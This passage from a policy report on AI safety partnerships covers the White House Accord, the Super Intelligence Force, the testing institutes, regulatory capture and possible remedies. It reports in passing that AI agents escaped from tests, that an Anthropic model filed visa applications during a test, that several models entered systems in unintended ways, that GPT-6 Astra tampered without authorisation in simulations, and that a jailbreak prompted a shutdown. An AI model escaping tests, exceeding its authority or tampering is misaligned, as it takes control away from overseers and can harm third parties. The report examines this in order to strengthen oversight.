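One good argument for keeping some of these groups small is secrecy. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous piece of information, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak from a group of *n* members is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten members, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. Real members differ, and careful checks lower the risk for each, but a larger group is almost always more likely to have a leak.

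Small groups also act faster than a committee of 200 would. When CAISI reported its attack on ChatGPT Agent, only two organisations had to talk, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic's further reason in the spring of 2026 was that it believed no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos Preview. If that was right, a general release would have given attackers and defenders the model's capabilities on the same day, and defenders take longer because they have to repair every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one.

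The counterargument is that these advantages are temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Until then, a closed group gives defenders time to make repairs. Whether outsiders benefit depends on how many repairs reach them in that time, and the open-source figures are discouraging. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. Careful disclosure may explain the low number, or attackers may have had easier targets.

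A small group's ability to decide quickly also matters less when decisions aren't the main cause of delay. Open-source repairs wait mainly for volunteers, who may have no access to the best models. Admitting more volunteers would speed up repairs, even though it would make the group larger.

A developer can keep dangerous details within a small group and still send warnings widely. The few people who can repair a flaw need the working exploit, but a hospital needs to know only that a patch exists and that it should install it immediately. The developer can also publish its rules for admission to the group, tell rejected applicants why they were turned down and let them appeal.

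On this evidence, it was reasonable to begin Mythos Preview with a small group. Keeping the group small becomes harder to defend each month, and Anthropic's move to open applications after six months was a step in the right direction. The rules for individuals remain the weakest part of both schemes.

### Gains, costs and evidence

The table brings together the testing, research, sharing and early-access arrangements. Evidence of a gain is strongest where someone has documented a particular repair.

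| Group | Main gains | Main costs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Free expert testing, warnings from rivals, influence over common methods, new customers | Staff time, free credits, exposure of unreleased models | Strong for testing, where companies and agencies both confirm that testers found flaws. Weak for the Forum's exchange, which publishes no figures |
| Small developers | Published tests, repairs to the open-source code they use | Later warnings than large rivals get, and little say in the rules | Good on who is absent from the lists. Nobody has measured the harm |
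| Agencies | Early knowledge of what models can do, access to company engineers | Scarce specialist staff, and dependence on companies' consent | Moderate. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations but published few of them |
| Infrastructure operators | Large ones can search their own systems early. Small ones get patches from suppliers and some subsidised tools | Work to install patches, fees, possible reliance on one supplier | Good that partners find many flaws. Weak for small operators, whose pilot has no results yet |
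| Researchers | Grants, limited access to stronger models | Refusals without reasons or appeal, limits on what they may publish | Good on the rules, which the companies publish. Only a few personal accounts of how they work in practice |
| The public | Safer models and software, if repairs reach the products people use | Public money, little information, and more known flaws waiting for a patch | Weak. Particular repairs are on record, but no study shows fewer successful attacks |

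## Who controls these arrangements, and can they be captured?

The same few companies take part in most of these arrangements, so it matters who directs the officials they deal with. In the United States, the White House took a more direct role in autumn 2026, when it signed a safety agreement with six companies and then set up a task force. At the time, CAISI was still small and CISA was still short of staff.

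### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

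The companies promised four layers of checks on their frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other people's systems.
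2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs.

The layers make sense together, because people who build a safeguard often miss its weaknesses, and a board can overrule managers who want to ignore an unfavorable audit. But the 308-word text doesn't name an auditor, require publication or set a penalty, as YAC News' *The Real AI Threat Isn't the Machines. It's Money, Power and Impunity* (2026) points out. YAC News is a campaigning outlet hostile to the signatories, but Mascellino also found no new regulatory requirements in the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

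The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the task force on 3 December. They then agreed to the following dates:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

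Outsiders can now check whether the companies have done these things on time. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor had examined any models. The White House says only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting by the January deadline, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards are also internal, so the six companies could each adopt different ones without publishing them.

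### The task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). The task force has no budget or legal powers of its own, so it must rely on the powers its members hold in their other jobs.

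The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

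Clayton and the national cyber director are leading work on the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system through which AI companies can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. CISA already runs a channel for such reports, but Geller found the agency "nowhere to be seen" in the new project. In May, Michael Daniel had told Axios that CISA would normally help policymakers understand how threats were changing but lacked "the bench strength" to do so.

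Without CISA's involvement, companies that use Michael's system could lose the 2015 sharing act's protection from lawsuits if the system sends reports straight to the Pentagon instead of the Department of Homeland Security.

Ferguson also heads the FTC, which, according to Stan, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped from tests. A company that tells the task force about another escape may therefore be informing the head of an agency that is investigating the company. The inquiry could also worry other evaluators, since METR's report is one of the best public records of what OpenAI's agents did.

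The task force took its first action before its first official meeting, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. It told AI companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs, although the task force cannot fine anyone.

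### What the testing institutes have to work with

IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If both sources count CAISI's budget in the same way, Britain already spends roughly the minimum that IFP thinks the United States should.

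The difference may affect what each institute finds. Transformer looked at the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. The reports listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. This is only a rough measure, because companies choose what to include in the reports and CAISI may have told them about flaws privately. CAISI did find the serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

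In July 2026 UK AISI warned that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An agency that can't pay for enough computing power has to run weaker tests or ask the company for help.

### What counts as capture

Capture means steering a public body or programme towards the interests of those it deals with and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. A captured agency might ignore dangers that are expensive to fix, or write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

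Capture is hard to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the shift. Otherwise it's easy to mistake other behavior for capture. An agency may agree with a company because it has seen good evidence, or publish little because it is short of staff or following orders from the White House.

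Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues officials dealt with, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The study did not measure how often capture happened, and it came before the American government renegotiated its testing agreements, opened Gold Eagle and signed the Accord.

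The charter of the administration's task force, quoted by Riley, calls for preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". That covers large companies using rules against small ones, but not an agency going easy on the companies it tests. The latter is the greater danger when most of the arrangements are voluntary.

### Dependence on companies' access and expertise

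A government tester that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason not to annoy the company. If testers softened a report after a company complained, or treated companies that cooperate more gently than those that don't, that would be good evidence of capture.

CAISI's 2026 assessments seem to fit this pattern because they focused on Chinese models, whose developers have no agreements with CAISI. But the administration reportedly made the decision to pause CAISI's public reports, and there is no public evidence that an American company asked for the pause. Officials may have wanted to protect American companies' reputations, or they may only have wanted to control announcements.

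The clearest evidence that access can affect a report comes from METR, a group outside government. Its researchers acknowledged that concern about future invitations had influenced parts of their report on the Hugging Face attack. Government testers face similar pressure whenever they need access to a company's next model.

A month after UK AISI disclosed unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models, Anthropic refused to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1. Safety concerns may explain the refusal better than retaliation does, but a tester would still notice that a company can withdraw access soon after bad publicity.

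### Staff who move between companies and government

Officials who used to work for an AI company may share its assumptions, and those who hope to join one may avoid offending it. To show that this affects policy, researchers would need to compare these officials' decisions with those of colleagues who have no such ties.

Many people move between AI companies and the organisations that scrutinise them, but there is little evidence of the effects. UK AISI advertises more than 100 technical staff, including former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, according to the personal website veda.ng. An institute would find it hard to test frontier models without hiring people who have built them. Former employees can also become critics. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, now runs Averi, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies.

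Conflicts of interest are more worrying when advisers keep their investments. In June 2026 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs*, reports that Andreessen's firm has billions of dollars at stake in decisions the board helps to shape, and that his financial disclosure is sealed. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, is due to advise the task force from outside government. This doesn't show that either man has given self-interested advice, but while Andreessen's disclosure is sealed, outsiders can't check which of the board's subjects affect his investments.

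### Money

If companies paid for the bodies that test them, signs of capture could include kinder findings about the companies that paid most, or funding cuts after a critical report. The risk of capture through funding is lower for CAISI and UK AISI, which are public bodies, than for an auditor that a developer hires. Company money is more visible in research. For example, OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, though the project does not test OpenAI's products.

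A government can also acquire a financial interest in a company's success. Hof (2026) reports in *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* that OpenAI had offered the federal government a stake by early July 2026. If the government accepted, it would profit from a company whose models its own agencies test. CAISI's staff would gain nothing personally, but a report that delayed a major release could reduce the value of the government's stake. The government would also have a reason to favour that company over its rivals when choosing contractors.

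### Who sets the agenda

Companies that help decide which dangers officials study, and how to measure them, can shape policy before anyone votes on it. Convincing evidence of capture would include early drafts showing that officials removed a topic at a company's request, or copied the company's wording against their own experts' advice.

Companies have had many opportunities to influence how the government reviews their models. In May 2026, the White House was discussing a working group of technology executives and officials to consider how to review new models, according to CGTN (2026), citing *The New York Times*. In August, the White House reviewed its testing framework with companies but did not plan to publish it. Outsiders can't compare the drafts, so they can't tell whether companies weakened the framework or corrected technical mistakes.

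Industry also has a large part in writing the standards that auditors will use. The Accord's signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors (OpenAI, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). YAC News complains that three of the Accord's signatories are building a body that would certify their own auditors. The conflict of interest is real, although assessors need criteria written by people who understand the technology. Hospitals, open-source developers and independent researchers could provide some balance if they had votes on the final text.

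The Department of Homeland Security set up a formal advisory board in 2024. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* describes its 22 members as leaders of the largest technology companies, though they also included some academics and civil rights advocates. Critics objected that open-source developers had too little say. Hogan Lovells notes that the department abolished the board in 2025 in the same order that ended CIPAC.

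The Accord also commits the companies to preventing their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently admitted their models had done. Companies may have shaped the text, but it still covers an embarrassing problem that they might have preferred to leave out.

### Promises in place of laws

Companies may make voluntary promises so that legislation seems unnecessary. Evidence of this would include lobbying papers that cite a promise as a reason to reject a bill, followed by the bill's defeat. It would also help to know whether the promise was weaker than the bill.

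The administration openly prefers promises from AI companies to regulation. On the day of the Accord, Vice President Vance told the companies to take the risks seriously themselves and not ask for a regulatory regime that "may make things worse", YAC News reports. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) also reports that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. This preference suits companies that want to avoid regulation, but that doesn't show they caused it, since an administration that already dislikes regulation doesn't need industry to persuade it not to pass laws.

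Some evidence suggests that voluntary commitments are not preventing binding rules. The Accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its reporting requirements. California and New York both passed safety laws after the voluntary promises of 2023. But OpenAI also wants a single national system instead of varying state rules, so a better test will come if Congress considers overriding state laws. If companies then present the Accord as a sufficient replacement, it will have helped them avoid binding rules.

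### When the government puts pressure on a company

Officials can also use these partnerships to get what they want from companies. They control contracts, security clearances and investigations, and can sometimes restrict a product. Federal contracts related to AI reached $675 million in the year to August 2023, up almost 150%, according to ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*.

Anthropic has felt this pressure most. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not accept these limits and designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled on separate designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026)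 reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The military has reason to worry about a supplier that could change a weapon's software during a war, but safety partnerships depend on the same ability. OpenAI could quickly repair the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent only because it still controlled the product.

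The June 2026 order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days over a jailbreak. It had a plausible safety purpose, unlike the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use, but there was no public rule for which jailbreaks justified a shutdown or what Anthropic had to do to end it. A company in that position has to negotiate with the same officials who will decide whether to restrict its next model.

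Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million a day, so an 18-day shutdown would cost $360 million. If the developer thinks that refusing a voluntary test would raise the chance of such a shutdown by two percentage points, the expected cost of refusing is $7.2 million. The developer would probably agree to any test that cost less than this in staff time and delay, even if no official had made a threat.

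Anthropic signed the Accord four days after losing in the appeals court. It may have wanted better relations with the government, but it had also supported outside testing for years, so its signature doesn't show that anyone forced it. Anthropic has continued its lawsuit. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign, and no penalty has become public. Companies can therefore still refuse, though refusing may be easier for a large company with many products than for one that depends on a single family of models.

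Pressure of this kind also discourages companies from reporting embarrassing incidents. Officials can expect more candour if they commit in advance to how they will use a report and keep safety cases separate from disputes over military contracts.

### Reasons to doubt that companies are in control

UK AISI has published findings unfavourable to AI companies, including reports on jailbreaks and on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised tampering in simulations. These reports are good evidence that companies don't control everything the institute publishes. They are weaker evidence about CAISI, whose findings on American models mostly remain private.

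Having several evaluators also makes it harder to hide a problem. If three evaluators each have a 30% chance of burying a serious finding and decide independently, the chance that all three bury it is less than 3%. But evaluators are not fully independent when they all need access from the same company. A developer can choose the friendliest evaluator, as Anthropic could when it kept UK AISI away from Mythos 5.1. Competition among evaluators works best on models that anyone can buy or download, because a company can't easily keep critics away from those.

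Defenders of partnerships also argue that governments have no other way to learn about unreleased models. That is largely true in the United States and Britain, where the testing institutes cannot compel companies to provide access. In the EU, the AI Office has legal powers to demand information, restrict a model or fine its developer. A government that wants to depend less on companies' goodwill can ask its legislature for similar powers. It would still need experts to interpret what it received, and a company under legal compulsion might volunteer less.

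### Remedies

No single remedy would prevent every way these arrangements could be captured. The table shows what each remedy could do and where companies or officials could still get around it.

| Remedy | Route it would block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to publish test results | Softer findings in return for access | Companies could refuse voluntary tests |
| Independent funding | Dependence on companies' money and computing power | Testers would still need access to models |
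| Cooling-off periods | Officials favouring a past or future employer | Recruitment would become harder |
| Outside seats on boards | Companies setting the agenda | Members without full information have little influence |
| Independent audits | Companies using voluntary promises as a substitute for real controls | Companies usually choose and pay the auditor |

Requiring CAISI to publish its findings would probably achieve the most for the least money. Congress could set a deadline of, say, 90 days after a model's release for publishing the main findings, with details that would help attackers removed. CAISI's staff could then tell a company that the law required publication, and White House officials could not quietly pause the reports. Companies might respond by refusing tests that are now confidential. CAISI could discourage this by publishing the names of developers that refused, though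 Congress would need to require access if many still refused.

More funding would help CAISI do thorough tests and keep experienced staff. Congress could provide the $84 million that IFP recommends for several years at a time, which would protect CAISI from White House retaliation and from dependence on companies. It could also charge every large developer a fixed fee, which would give companies little influence over test results as long as they couldn't reduce or direct their payments.

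A long ban on moving between government and industry would do more harm than good, because few people have the necessary skills and companies pay far more. A narrower rule would keep new officials away from their former employer's models for a year or two. It would also require officials to disclose any job talks with a company they test. Outside advisers such as Andreessen could publish a list of their relevant investments and stay out of decisions that affect those investments.

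Seats for outsiders would be most useful on the bodies that write standards and supervise the Accord. The task force is supposed to work with consumer groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, but its four leaders are all government officials. Representatives of these groups would need to see drafts early and be able to publish a dissent. Otherwise, companies could use the representatives' presence to make an agreement look more widely supported than it was.

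Audits are the hardest remedy to get right. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* says that auditors can usually reach a model only through the same interface as paying customers, so they may learn little about its training or how it behaves without safeguards. The Accord doesn't specify what access its auditors will have. CEPA reports that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already has certified auditors, and that AWS, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their businesses. But these audits mainly check how a company manages risk, and a company with excellent procedures can still release a dangerous model.

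An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their work (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Chimney smoke is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, but the Accord's companies could still let a neutral body assign auditors and pay them from a common fund.

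Companies may need more pressure to accept a thorough audit. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that large customers could demand audits before buying a model, and that insurers could require them before covering a business that relies on AI. Some states are trying a more public approach. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Connecticut will choose the safety outcomes, and independent experts will check whether developers meet them. Fathom promotes this model, so its account is more reliable on what the states have started than on whether the model will work.

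None of these remedies would do much about pressure from government. To limit that pressure, officials should have to give written reasons when they restrict a model, apply criteria they published beforehand, and allow a quick appeal to someone outside the agency. With such criteria, Anthropic would have known in June how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a shutdown and what repairs would end it. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed severity scale could supply some of the technical terms, but the Forum's members would have an interest in setting the threshold high, so a public body should make the final choice.
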